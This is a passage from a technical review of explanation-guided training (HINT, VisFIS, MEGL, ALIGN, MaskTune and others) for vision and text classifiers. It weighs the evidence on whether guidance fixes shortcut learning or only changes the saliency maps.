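Ying and colleagues built their own splits with changed answer frequencies from three datasets: CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes and exact masks; GQA, which has questions generated from detailed annotations of photographs; and VQA-HAT. On VQA-HAT, they left out yes/no and counting questions so that a model could not gain accuracy just by answering "no" less often. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on test data like the training data and then on shifted data.

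| Training of UpDn | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 / 36.8 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 28.8 |
| Random parts of the input removed | 71.7 / 39.1 | 51.6 / 31.7 | 38.0 / 29.3 |
| HINT | 71.3 / 38.0 | 51.4 / 32.0 | 36.9 / 27.4 |
| Self-critical reasoning (first loss) | 71.5 / 37.3 | 51.5 / 31.6 | 37.2 / 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 / 43.8 | 54.8 / 34.9 | 38.8 / 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random regions | 69.7 / 33.3 | 49.8 / 29.9 | 37.2 / 27.5 |

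VisFIS improved accuracy on both kinds of test data, but when it used random regions, accuracy was lower than with ordinary training. The earlier methods had no reliable effect here, which supports Shrestha and colleagues.

VisFIS needs to fail with random regions, but that test is easy to pass. If the random scores happen to mark the banana as unimportant, the uncertainty objective trains the model to be unsure when shown the banana. The comparison with the best training that uses no human regions is more informative. On shifted data, VisFIS beat it by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.1 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT. The gain was largest on CLEVR-XAI, where the masks were perfect. It was smaller with LXMERT, a stronger, pretrained transformer, which went from 73.8% to 74.8% on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions.

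Each objective helped on its own. Ordinary training scored 36.8% on shifted CLEVR-XAI questions, while alignment scored 41.6%, foreground-only training 40.9%, invariance 38.9% and uncertainty 38.3%. Researchers retested these objectives in 2026, and the next section covers the results.

### When a plausible explanation predicts a right answer

Comparing models on CLEVR-XAI, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between how plausible a model's explanations are and how accurate it is (0.14 ± 0.19). A stronger correlation would be expected if guidance worked by bringing a model's explanations closer to human ones. The complete VisFIS model was seven points more accurate than the unguided one on shifted data, but its explanations were less plausible, scoring 22.7 against 28.8 on the study's rank-correlation measure.

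They then divided about four million predictions on individual questions by how faithful the explanation was. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among the least faithful, plausibility had essentially no relation to whether the answer was correct.

This would be expected if a right answer usually depends on the right region, but only a faithful explanation can show whether the model used that region. Ying and colleagues suggest that guidance works by making faithful explanations more plausible, though they acknowledge that the trend may not be causal. Easy questions could also produce the trend if models tend to answer them correctly and rely on the obvious object.

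Their other measures of good reasoning did not improve predictions of how well a model copes with new answer frequencies. Across models, accuracy on ordinary test data had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding scores for accuracy on the foreground, uncertainty without the foreground and invariance to the background lowered the correlation to 0.852.

### Missing objects and lenient tests

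Guidance can't teach a model to use an object that is missing from its input. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that needed information was usually missing in their GQA experiments, because object detectors overlook and misname things. Only 30% of the training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them, compared with 27% of the ordinary test questions and 26% of the shifted ones.

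The usual way of marking relevant regions made the problem worse, because it counts any detected region that overlaps the right location as relevant. It marked an average of 5.4 regions per question, but only 2.6 remained when Reich and Schultz also required a region's content to match the annotated object.

To see what guidance could do under better conditions, they described every region by its name, attributes and position, and corrected wrong or missing descriptions in the training data. They didn't correct the test data, but used only test questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. The table gives UpDn's accuracy on shifted GQA questions, with the change from unguided training in brackets.

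| Guidance | Usual training, all test questions | Corrected training, selected test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 62.5 |
| Attention supervision | 42.3 (−0.9) | 66.2 (+3.6) |
| HINT | 41.8 (−1.4) | 64.2 (+1.6) |
| Self-critical reasoning | 42.9 (−0.3) | 64.3 (+1.8) |
| VisFIS | 44.1 (+0.9) | 68.8 (+6.3) |

Three of the four methods did harm under the usual conditions, but all four helped under the corrected ones, including the attention supervision that Selvaraju and colleagues had found useless. However, correcting the descriptions helped about as much as the best guidance, raising the accuracy of unguided training on the selected questions from 55.9% to 62.5%.

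The corrections require an annotated list of the objects in each training photograph, so the experiment shows what guidance could achieve but isn't a practical method. Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit from guidance on VQA-HAT. The available annotations for that dataset cover only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 in GQA, and many of its questions require common sense and don't refer clearly to an object.

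In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) ask whether the shifted tests require a model to use the image at all. They start from the rule that, in an ideal test, a model can be right only if it uses the relevant part of the image and reasons correctly from it. No correct answer should then be badly grounded, but better grounding might not raise accuracy, because the reasoning could still be wrong.

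Existing tests are far from this ideal. On GQA questions with shifted answer frequencies, UpDn was 44.6% accurate, but 29.7 of those points came from answers that did not depend properly on the relevant objects. The proportion was almost the same for the more accurate LXMERT, at 36.2 of 53.5 points. On ordinary GQA questions, such answers accounted for 45.9 of UpDn's 64.5 points. Shifting the answer frequencies therefore reduced the badly grounded share of UpDn's correct answers only from 71% to 67%.

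Some of these answers may be reasonable inferences from context, such as naming a sport from the court when the detector missed the racket. But if a model can pass a test this way, the test can't show whether guidance made the model use the right evidence, and it can also hide an improvement in grounding.

HINT and self-critical reasoning raised VQA-CP scores by seven to ten points, but these gains are not evidence that human regions helped, so very little of the original case for either method remains. The smaller gains from VisFIS are better evidence, because they appear on both ordinary and shifted data and disappear when random regions replace the human ones. The results on corrected data make it plausible that poor inputs had hidden some of the benefit, at least for questions about clearly identifiable objects.

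### Regions and reasons together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) combine marked regions with written reasons in *MEGL*. They converted two collections of photographs with explanations into classification tasks, so their model names an object or an action rather than answering open-ended questions. All 4,790 object photographs have a written reason, but only 402 have marked regions. Of the 11,511 action photographs, 1,185 have marked regions.

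Training proceeds in four steps:

1. An image classifier predicts the label, and Grad-CAM produces a saliency map for it.
2. Where a person has marked regions, an explanation loss takes the absolute difference between the map and the marks.
3. Where nobody has, another loss compares the map with the average of all the human maps.
4. A language model receives the classifier's features and a copy of the photograph weighted by the map, and learns to write the human reason.

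The loss on the written reason also trains the classifier, since the language model can write a better reason if the map keeps the relevant part of the photograph. A written reason can therefore improve a map that has no human marks. The third step is cruder because it penalizes a correct map of an object at the edge if the marked objects are mostly near the centre.

With a vision transformer as the classifier, accuracy rose from 78.6% to 83.2% on objects and from 88.5% to 89.8% on actions. Overlap with human regions also rose, from 0.332 to 0.352 on objects and from 0.335 to 0.368 on actions. With a ResNet-18, accuracy rose by 1.5 points on objects and 0.5 points on actions.

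The benefit of combining marked regions with reasons is less clear. On objects, the transformer reached 82.1% with marked regions alone, 82.2% with reasons alone and 82.3% with both. The spacing of these figures implies a test set of about 720 photographs, so the three versions differ by one or two photographs. The comparison with the average map accounts for the remaining 0.8 points, or six photographs.

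Several older explanation losses, including CDEP and RES, also brought the transformer to between 81.5% and 82.1%. Since such different kinds of guidance give nearly the same gain, the gain may well come from regularization. Shuffling the reasons and marked regions among the photographs would test this, as random regions did for HINT.

Zhang and colleagues measure the faithfulness of the written reasons with CLIPScore, which rates how well a text matches an image. But a sentence can describe a photograph accurately and still misstate why the classifier chose its label.

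### Supervising an explanation or an output

Gao and colleagues' general objective applies the label loss to the model's output and the explanation loss to what an explainer extracts from the model. Several of the methods here use human regions but do not supervise an extracted explanation.

| Method | What training adjusts | Type of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| HINT, self-critical reasoning | Gradients of answers with respect to regions | Explanation |
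| VisFIS: invariance, alignment | Attributions | Explanation |
| VisFIS: foreground-only, uncertainty | Answers to altered inputs | Output |
| MEGL: marked regions, average map | The classifier's saliency map | Explanation |
| MEGL: written reasons | Text from the attached language model | Output, which also trains the map |
| Vision-language model that writes boxes | The coordinates it writes | Output |

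The last row is an increasingly natural option, because a vision-language model can write the corners of a box as easily as it writes a word. GazeX, the 2026 model trained on radiologists' gaze, learns to predict where they looked by writing boxes. Training can compare the written box with a human one directly, or use reinforcement learning to reward overlap between the two. Both approaches supervise an output, and the reward can be computed from the written box without extracting anything from inside the model.

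In their second paper, Reich and Schultz make the same distinction between work that tests whether an answer relies on a region and work that adds finding the region as an extra task. They note that the second kind has no concrete connection to the prediction.

Suppose a model is asked what color a banana is, and it gets one point for the right answer and up to one more for the overlap between its box and the human box. If the model answers "yellow" for any banana, it can draw a perfect box around a yellow one and get both points. It can then draw an equally good box around a green banana and still answer "yellow". Training on enough green bananas would discourage this through the reward for the answer, but the reward for the box would not help.

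The answer depends more closely on the box if the model has to work from an enlarged crop of it instead of the full photograph, as in methods that extract a passage from a document before classifying it. The model can still ignore the crop and answer from the question alone, which recolouring the banana inside the box would reveal. Training a second model with rewards for random boxes would show whether the human boxes improved the first model's accuracy.

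## Does the model change, or only its explanation?

Training can lower an explanation loss in two ways. The network can start to rely on different evidence, or its explanation can change while its decisions still depend on the same evidence. Researchers can rarely tell which has happened from real photographs and X-rays, because nobody knows every cue these images contain. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore built artificial images in which they controlled both the right evidence and the shortcut.

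### Clothes on photographic backgrounds

Each image in the dataset shows a small grey picture of a clothing item from one of ten classes, resized, rotated and pasted at a random place on a photograph. The network has to name the item. Every version of the dataset except a clean one adds one shortcut: a coloured patch in the upper-left corner, a type of background that goes with the item's class, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50, 80 or 95% of the 20,000 training images, where chance would be 10%. The rationale is the outline of the item.

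They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. For guidance they used the four VisFIS objectives, first one at a time and then all together, and made four measurements:

- Robustness is accuracy on 5,000 test images in which the shortcut is random.
- Reliance is accuracy on images that show only the clothing, minus accuracy on images that show only the shortcut. A network that gets 70% right from the clothing and 40% from the patch scores 30 points.
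- Plausibility is the share of a map's total importance that falls inside the item's outline.
- Faithfulness is a deletion score, computed for the class that the network predicts.

For the deletion score, they remove pixels in steps of 5%, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. $M_i$ and $L_i$ record whether the prediction survives step $i$ in each case:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i-M_i),\qquad w_i=\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

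With 20 steps, a difference at the first step adds 1 to the score, and the same difference at the tenth adds 0.17. A map therefore scores well if deleting the few pixels it ranks highest changes the prediction but deleting the few it ranks lowest doesn't.

The unguided networks learned the shortcuts. As the shortcut grew stronger, their accuracy rose on test images that shared it and fell on test images where it was random.

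Foreground-only training corrected this best, raising average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points when the shortcut was random. The gains were clearest with patches and with strongly predictive backgrounds, where the ResNet18 also came to rely more on the clothing. The two objectives that act on attributions, invariance and alignment, gained at most 1.6 points on average, but they raised the share of importance inside the outline by up to 14 points, far more reliably than foreground-only training did. Training the network to be uncertain when the clothing is hidden rarely helped. No objective made a notable difference on clean data.

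Colour casts were hard to correct. Cutting an image down to a coat removes a patch or a misleading background, but the coat keeps its tint, so the supposedly clean training image still contains the shortcut. Invariance and alignment were more competitive here, though their gains were small and inconsistent.

The improvement in the maps also depended on how Dembinsky and colleagues computed them. They had supervised the plain input gradient, and the gains extended to two closely related methods, integrated gradients and input gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image. Gains were weaker and less consistent for three methods that hide parts of the image and measure the effect. If the networks had thoroughly changed what they relied on, the maps from those methods should have improved similarly.

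### Better behaviour, better maps, lower faithfulness

After the ResNet18 was trained with all four objectives on the strongest patch shortcut, its accuracy rose on images with random patches. It also did better than before when given only the clothing and worse when given only the patch, and its maps shifted towards the clothing. Puzzlingly, the faithfulness score still fell across the explanation methods.

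Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanation had changed more than the network. Suppose the patch accounts for 80% of the decision before guidance and 40% afterwards, while its share of the map drops from 80% to 10%. Both the network and the look of the map have improved, but the map now understates the patch's influence. Deleting the highest-ranked pixels removes parts of the clothing and leaves the patch, which may be enough to preserve the prediction.

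The score may also favour compact evidence. Deleting 5% of the image can remove most or all of a small patch but only part of a coat, and the first deletions count most. A network that switched from relying on the patch to relying on the coat could therefore score lower even if its map described its behaviour perfectly. Dembinsky and colleagues themselves ask whether deletion scores capture the right notion of faithfulness for guided models.

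### How far the benchmark can be trusted

Artificial images make these measurements possible, but they also favour foreground-only training, because the outlines are nearly perfect and two of the three shortcuts lie largely outside them. The attribution objectives used only the input gradient as a guidance signal, and a different signal might have changed the networks more. The combined objective reused the weights chosen for its four parts, which were not tuned together.

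A more serious problem is that Dembinsky and colleagues tried five weights for each objective, kept the one with the highest accuracy on the random-shortcut test images, and then reported the accuracy on those same images. An appendix says they tuned the weight on validation data, but for the main results they used the test images. If an objective had no effect and its measured accuracy varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five weights would still show an average gain of about 1.2 points. A bias of that size matters little for a gain of 4.8 points but rather more for a gain of 1.6. Choosing weights this way does not explain why foreground-only training won, because every objective had the same advantage.

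People repairing a real classifier usually have no such test images to guide their choices. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods using small validation sets that contained the same strong shortcut as the training data. Very few validation images broke that pattern, so choosing settings with them was unreliable. The method that worked most consistently in their comparison also changes the training data, by adding copies of images with small edits that flip the network's decision.

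### How a map moves without the decision

Part of the answer is simple algebra. A classifier computes one logit per class, and only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can therefore add any function $g$ of the input to all the logits:

$$\tilde f_i(x)=f_i(x)+g(x),\qquad \nabla\tilde f_i(x)=\nabla f_i(x)+\nabla g(x)$$

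Every probability stays the same for every possible input, but the gradient of each logit changes by whatever $\nabla g$ happens to be.

For example, the logistic model with weights of 1 and 3, where the second input is the shortcut, can be written with two logits, $f_1=x_1+3x_2$ and $f_2=0$. The gradient of the first logit is $(1,3)$, so the map correctly shows the model's reliance on the shortcut. Adding $g=3x_1-3x_2$ to both logits changes the first to $4x_1$ and the second to $3x_1-3x_2$. Their difference is still $x_1+3x_2$, so the model makes the same predictions, but the gradient of the first logit is now $(4,0)$ and the map no longer shows the shortcut.

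*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the same trick on a convolutional network, radically altering the Grad-CAM map while leaving the output probabilities unchanged. The trick does not affect gradients of log probabilities, which Ross and colleagues penalized in 2017, or the difference between two logits that GradMask used.

Those gradients also describe only tiny changes to the input. Training can make a network insensitive to small changes in a patch of each training image, but the prediction may still change when the whole patch is removed. Neither argument proves that guided networks behave this way. They show that a network trained with an explanation loss, which rewards a better map, can produce one without making better decisions.

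Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found evidence that training takes this route. They trained a language model to classify sentences from film reviews while supervising one attribution method, either the attention in the top layer alone or attention rollout, which combines the attention of all layers. Then they checked other attribution methods, including DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole network. In a second version of each experiment, they forced the explanation loss down to nearly its lowest possible value.

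The table gives results without and with guidance, averaged over 15 runs. Agreement is the percent chance that a word in the rationale ranks above one outside it. The last column is the mean F1 over four collections of other reviews.

| Guidance | Agreement, supervised method | Agreement, DecompX | F1, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.5 → 57.8 | 90.1 → 91.0 |
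| Top-layer attention, loss forced down | 35.6 → 87.6 | 57.5 → 56.8 | 90.1 → 89.8 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.5 → 57.4 | 90.1 → 90.9 |
| Attention rollout, loss forced down | 27.9 → 89.1 | 57.5 → 81.3 | 90.1 → 88.1 |

Supervising the top layer greatly changed its attention but left the DecompX attributions unchanged. When Ferreira and colleagues examined each layer separately, only the top one had become more plausible. The loss did not constrain the layers below, so they could still use any words in the input.

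A loss on rollout is harder to satisfy this way because rollout covers every layer. Under ordinary training, the network barely reduced this loss. When forced to reduce it, the network relied more on the highlighted words but classified unfamiliar reviews less accurately. The small gains in the first and third rows therefore can't come from greater reliance on the rationale. They come partly from fewer bad runs, which suggests a regularization effect, as with the random image regions in visual question answering.

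The forced version is an extreme setting, and Ferreira and colleagues tested only one model on one task. Their rationales also came from a heuristic, which may have caused some of the accuracy loss by leaving out useful words. But the result undermines the usual account of why guidance helps on new data, at least for sentiment.

### Why the target stops being a test

Dembinsky and colleagues link these failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. In an unguided network, a map that highlights the coat is some evidence that the network uses the coat, because nothing in training rewarded highlighting it. An explanation loss adds that reward, so the map may highlight the coat merely because doing so lowers the loss, even if the network doesn't use it.

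The second route is often easier. If a patch predicts the label in 95% of training images, a network that stops using it loses accuracy on the training data. Changing the map while still using the patch avoids that loss. Viviano and colleagues had already found with X-rays that better maps don't imply better results at another hospital.

Foreground-only training avoids this failure because it doesn't constrain an explanation map. The network has to classify a coat without the patch, but it can still learn to use the coat in cropped images and the patch in whole ones. This is one reason to test it on whole images with the wrong patch.

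### Targets from the physics of a crack

Attribution guidance has worked better where the target came from a physical law. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained a network to find the tip of a fatigue crack in an aluminium sheet. Its input is a camera-measured map of how far each point on the surface moves under load. Unguided networks tended to rely on the path of the crack, where these measurements are full of artifacts.

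The Williams series, a standard formula in fracture mechanics, predicts how stress spreads around a crack tip. Its leading stress term grows as $1/\sqrt{r}$, where $r$ is the distance from the tip. Talies and colleagues used the formula to create a target for the model's explanation without anyone having to draw it. They fitted the formula to the measured movements, calculated the stress at each point, and used the areas of high stress as the target for a map from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM.

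They also trained networks towards deliberately useless targets in the corners of the image. The table gives averages over ten runs. The segmentation loss measures how poorly the marked area matches the true tip. The reliability column is for a much larger specimen than the one used in training. The deletion score measures how well the prediction holds up when the highlighted points are removed, so a lower score means a more faithful explanation.

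| Target for the map | Segmentation loss | Reliability, new specimen | Deletion score, before → after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| High-stress area, all or nothing | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| High-stress area, graded | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Two corners, graded | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52 → 0.55 |

Talies and colleagues could move the maps towards an empty corner without making segmentation worse, another case in which the map changed but the decision did not. However, those maps became less faithful, while maps guided by the stress field became more faithful. The corner targets are the most useful part of the experiment because they show that measuring faithfulness can distinguish good targets from bad ones, although its results on the clothing images were confusing.

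The evidence for better generalization is weaker. Reliability is the share of samples in which the network marks exactly one connected area. It doesn't measure whether that area is in the right place, because the new specimen has no labels. Networks guided by the graded target were less reliable than unguided ones, and their reliability varied widely between runs, even though the graded target uses the same physics as the all-or-nothing one. Talies and colleagues selected each network at its lowest validation loss and reported that loss, so the losses show the best each method can do.

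The gain in segmentation may not depend on the physics, either. The label marks only a 5-by-5 square of points, while the stress field around the tip covers a far larger area, so the target may simply have given the network a stronger signal about where the tip is. Training with a plain disc around the tip as the target would test this. Few other fields have a formula for where the evidence should lie, and Talies and colleagues concede that suitable targets are scarce.

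### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The clothing benchmark starts with a shortcut that its designers planted. In practice, someone has to notice the fault first, and explanations are a poor way of finding it. In their hand X-ray study, Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps reveal a hospital tag mainly to people who already suspect it. They also blurred the background of the images in one class, and all the attribution methods struggled to reveal that shortcut even when the researchers knew to look for it.

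The maps also raised false alarms. In the dog-breed task, Adebayo and colleagues compared input-gradient maps of tagged photographs with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Maps from networks that relied on the tag scored 0.71, while maps from networks that ignored it scored 0.76. A developer who saw the tag highlighted and added a penalty could therefore be correcting a fault that didn't exist.

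Warning people about possible shortcuts did not help much. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network for use on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who had been warned and saw gradient maps gave the faulty network a median of 3. Only those who saw scores for named concepts, including the shortcut, rejected it, with a median of 2.

A model that relies on a shortcut can also make errors when the shortcut is missing. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognize sheep by a red patch and then classified sheep without the patch as cows. A Grad-CAM map of such an image can't highlight the patch, because the image doesn't contain it. Tracing the error back to the most influential training image, and to the pixels that mattered in it, revealed the patch.

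Other methods search for shortcuts without a suspect in mind:

- SpRAy groups the attribution maps of many images, so that a cluster of maps highlighting a corner stands out. Delzer and Bender found that it struggled with complex features and with very rare exceptions to the shortcut.
- *UNMASK* (2026) looks for attributes of a text that are associated with a label, then tests whether the classifier relies on them.
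- *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks inside a vision transformer for concepts that the network uses to recognize a class but that rarely accompany the class in unbiased data. It reports examples for freight cars and hummingbirds.

A person still has to judge the candidates these methods produce. For example, the word "terrible" in a film review is associated with a label and influences the classifier, but it is good evidence. The search through a vision transformer replaces that judgement with a comparison against unbiased data, which someone must first obtain.

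*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that many correction methods require knowing the shortcut in advance. Rationales that mark the right evidence depend less on this knowledge. For example, the outline of a coat excludes every patch outside it, whether or not anyone suspected that patch. But building a test that breaks a shortcut still requires knowing what the shortcut is.

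### What a convincing study would report

In the skin-cancer photographs, only benign lesions had plasters beside them. A study claiming that guidance stopped a network from relying on plasters should add them to photographs of cancers, remove them from photographs of benign lesions, and report how often the diagnosis changes when only the plaster has changed. This test measures reliance without any explanation method, so an explanation loss can't distort the result.

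The study should also report accuracy over several training runs on ordinary photographs, photographs with the plasters reversed, and photographs from another clinic. The researchers would have to choose the weight of the explanation loss without using any of those test images. If they also report maps, they should draw them with a method not used in training and check their faithfulness before and after guidance, preferably with more than one deletion procedure.

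Two controls would show where any gain came from. One network should train with the lesion outlines moved to the wrong place, like the random regions used in visual question answering. Another should train on the lesions alone, with no explanation loss, because this worked better on the clothing images than using the outlines in an explanation loss. Guidance has worked if the diagnoses no longer depend on the plaster, even if the explanation maps look no better than before.

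## Guidance without human annotation of every example

Marking the evidence in every training example is slow, and roughly doubled the labelling time for most of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators. Highlights and outlines are also noisier than labels, because two people who agree on the answer may mark different parts of the input. Rough boxes on a few images, or a list of identity words, reduce the work, but a person still has to specify the evidence. Several methods try to identify the right evidence without a person, and the source they use instead largely determines which shortcuts they can correct.

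### Masks made by another network

A ready-made segmentation model can outline objects in photographs with almost no human effort. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) works on photographs of nearly any subject, but its outlines don't depend on the image's label. *From Attribution to Action* shows a photograph of dogs in which SAM mostly outlines the surroundings.

To test such masks, the researchers blurred everything outside them and ran trained classifiers on the resulting images. On the VOC2007 photo collection, an ordinary classifier scored 85.4% on whole photographs, 80.0% when only SAM's regions stayed sharp, and 85.9% with masks from the researchers' generator. On the LabelMe collection, the scores were 80.8%, 75.1% and 81.1%. The comparison favours their generator, which they had trained to preserve a classifier's predictions.

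Their method, ALIGN, trains a classifier $f$ and a mask generator $M$ in turn. The classifier first trains alone for 200 steps. After that, each step updates the generator while the classifier stays fixed, then updates the classifier. The generator's loss is

$$L_{\text{mask}}=\big(f_y(x\odot M)-f_y(x\odot(1-M))-1\big)^2+\lambda_1\lVert M\rVert_1+\lambda_2L_{\text{smooth}}$$

where $f_y$ is the probability of the right class, $x\odot M$ is the image inside the mask and $x\odot(1-M)$ is the rest. If the classifier gives the right class a probability of 0.9 from the inside and 0.3 from the rest, the first term is $(0.6-1)^2=0.16$. The other two terms favour small masks and smooth ones. The classifier's loss then rewards a Grad-CAM map that matches the mask.

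The table gives accuracy, in percent, for different targets during training. VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09 make up the VLCS benchmark.

| Target for the Grad-CAM map | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| SAM's masks | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| The photograph's brightness | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| ALIGN's learned masks | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

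The paper's text says that SAM's masks improved on training without a target, but they actually lowered accuracy on all four collections. They even did worse than using brightness as the target, which contains no information about where the object is. ALIGN's masks clearly beat SAM's, but they improved on training without a target by at most 1.3 points.

There is a partly sound theoretical argument that a mask should cover everything relevant and nothing else. A model that ignores the background keeps its predictions when only the background changes. A model that ignores part of the object loses useful evidence, which can raise but never lower its lowest possible error on familiar data.

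But one of the paper's bounds is false. It limits the change in squared error between training and test data to four times the change in the average prediction, provided the labels have the same spread in both. Suppose the labels are −1 and 1 equally often, and a model takes the kind of shortcut that guidance is supposed to correct, copying the labels from a background that matches them in training and contradicts them in testing. The average prediction is zero both times, so the bound allows no change in squared error, but the error rises from 0 to 4.

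The results on unfamiliar data are also mixed. When trained on one VLCS collection and tested on another, ALIGN had the highest accuracy in eight of the twelve pairings. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, it had the highest accuracy in one of twelve pairings and the highest AUC in six. Its average accuracy there was 31.8%, compared with 31.1% for ordinary training and 32.7 to 34.5% for three other methods that use no annotation.

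In ALIGN, the information about which evidence is right comes from the labels, through the classifier. Suppose the classifier recognizes a coat by a coloured patch, giving the right class a probability of 0.95 from the patch alone and 0.10 from everything else. The first term of the generator's loss is then 0.02 for a mask over the patch and 3.4 for a mask over everything else. The preference for small masks also favours the patch. The explanation loss then trains the classifier to highlight the patch even more strongly.

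### Hiding what the model already uses

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, make the opposite assumption and treat whatever the classifier relies on as suspect. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way.
2. For every training image, compute a variant of Grad-CAM for the predicted class, and black out the pixels that score more than two standard deviations above the image's mean.
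3. Fine-tune the classifier on the blacked-out images for a single pass, with a low learning rate.

Longer fine-tuning made the classifier forget what it had learned. The idea resembles the method of Ross and colleagues, who repeatedly disallowed the features with the largest gradients and trained again.

In one experiment, a classifier had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A blue square appeared on 99% of the training images in the first group and 1% of those in the second, and this association was reversed in the test images. MaskTune reached 98.3% accuracy, while blacking out random squares instead gave only 59.1%.

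MaskTune also helps on real photographs. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a classifier can treat a man's face as a sign of dark hair. MaskTune raised accuracy on the worst group from 47.2% to 78.0% but lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 91.3%.

On Waterbirds, a less extreme dataset than Waterbirds-100, masking raised worst-group accuracy from 80.8% to 86.4%. The researchers had first removed images that contained both kinds of bird and corrected mislabelled species. In earlier work, ordinary training had scored 60% on the original data, so cleaning the data apparently helped far more than masking did.

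MaskTune shifts a classifier to better evidence when the shortcut occupies a small area, the map highlights it, and enough of the right evidence remains visible. With two coloured patches on each digit, one round of masking raised accuracy on the reversed test only from 18.6% to 24.7%, since the classifier could switch to the other patch. A second round, which kept the first round's masks and added new ones, raised it to 97.0%.

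The method hides the right evidence if the classifier was already using it. For example, if a network recognizes lung nodules by the nodule itself, masking removes the nodule from the scan but keeps the label "nodule". Fine-tuning can then lower the loss only by using something else that predicts the label, perhaps a mark left by the scanner. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues accept that their method hides the first clues "whether they are spurious or not". They argue that a model with several clues copes better when one is missing. This is reasonable for recognizing a cow, which can be identified by its head or its hide, but less so for a diagnosis that depends on one small spot.

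On ImageNet, where the researchers had planted no shortcut, overall accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 78.2%. They point to large gains in some classes, such as a rise from 25% to 80% for "projectile, missile", but losses in other classes must have outweighed these. ImageNet also has another, nearly identical class called "missile", so some of the gain may come from the model swapping one label for the other.

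The researchers acknowledge that masking also can't remove a faint change to every pixel, such as a camera's tint. They suggest repeating the masking until the classifier can no longer fit the training data. But they note that large networks can fit random data, which makes failure to fit an unreliable signal to stop.

The original and fine-tuned classifiers can also work as a pair that gives no label when the product of their probabilities is low. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the pair labeled about 90% of the images and got 4.7% of those wrong, compared with 6.5% for a method that used one network's confidence. This use doesn't require deciding which classifier has the better evidence.

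### Explanations that should agree

Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, start from a property that a good explanation should have. If someone shifts or flips a photograph of a dog, the heat map should shift or flip with it. They also want the map to be specific to the photograph, so they compare it with the maps of other photographs:

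$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i\,g(x_i),\;g(T_i\,x_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i\,g(x_i),\;g(T_j\,x_j))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $g$ returns the Grad-CAM map for the network's top-ranked class, $T_i$ is a random combination of scaling, cropping and flipping, and "sim" is cosine similarity. The positive pair is the transformed map of image $i$ and the map of the transformed image. The negatives are the maps of the other images in the batch, each with its own random transformation. The constant $\tau$ is 0.5.

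With a single negative, similarities of 0.9 for the positive pair and 0.5 for the negative give a loss of 0.37. If the similarity to the negative falls to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.18. Without negatives, a network could minimize the loss by highlighting every image evenly. *Semi-supervised Image Classification with Grad-CAM Consistency* (2021) applies a loss without negatives to unlabelled images, penalizing the squared difference between the maps of an image and its altered copy. It also requires the predicted labels to agree, but this doesn't prevent an even map.

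On ImageNet, the contrastive loss raised the share of a ResNet50's map that fell inside the object's box from 54.8% to 71.8%. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%, and training took about 100 hours instead of 70. A ResNet18 lost more accuracy (3.4 points), and the share of its map inside the box rose less (11.4 points). Pillai and colleagues accept the trade-off because their main aim is consistent explanations.

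They chose this approach because they consider the ground truth for an explanation poorly defined. A network can recognize a dog by its face, its fur or its tail, and each would be a valid explanation. The same uncertainty also affects the choice of negatives. Two photographs of dogs in the same position should probably have similar maps, but the loss still pushes them apart.

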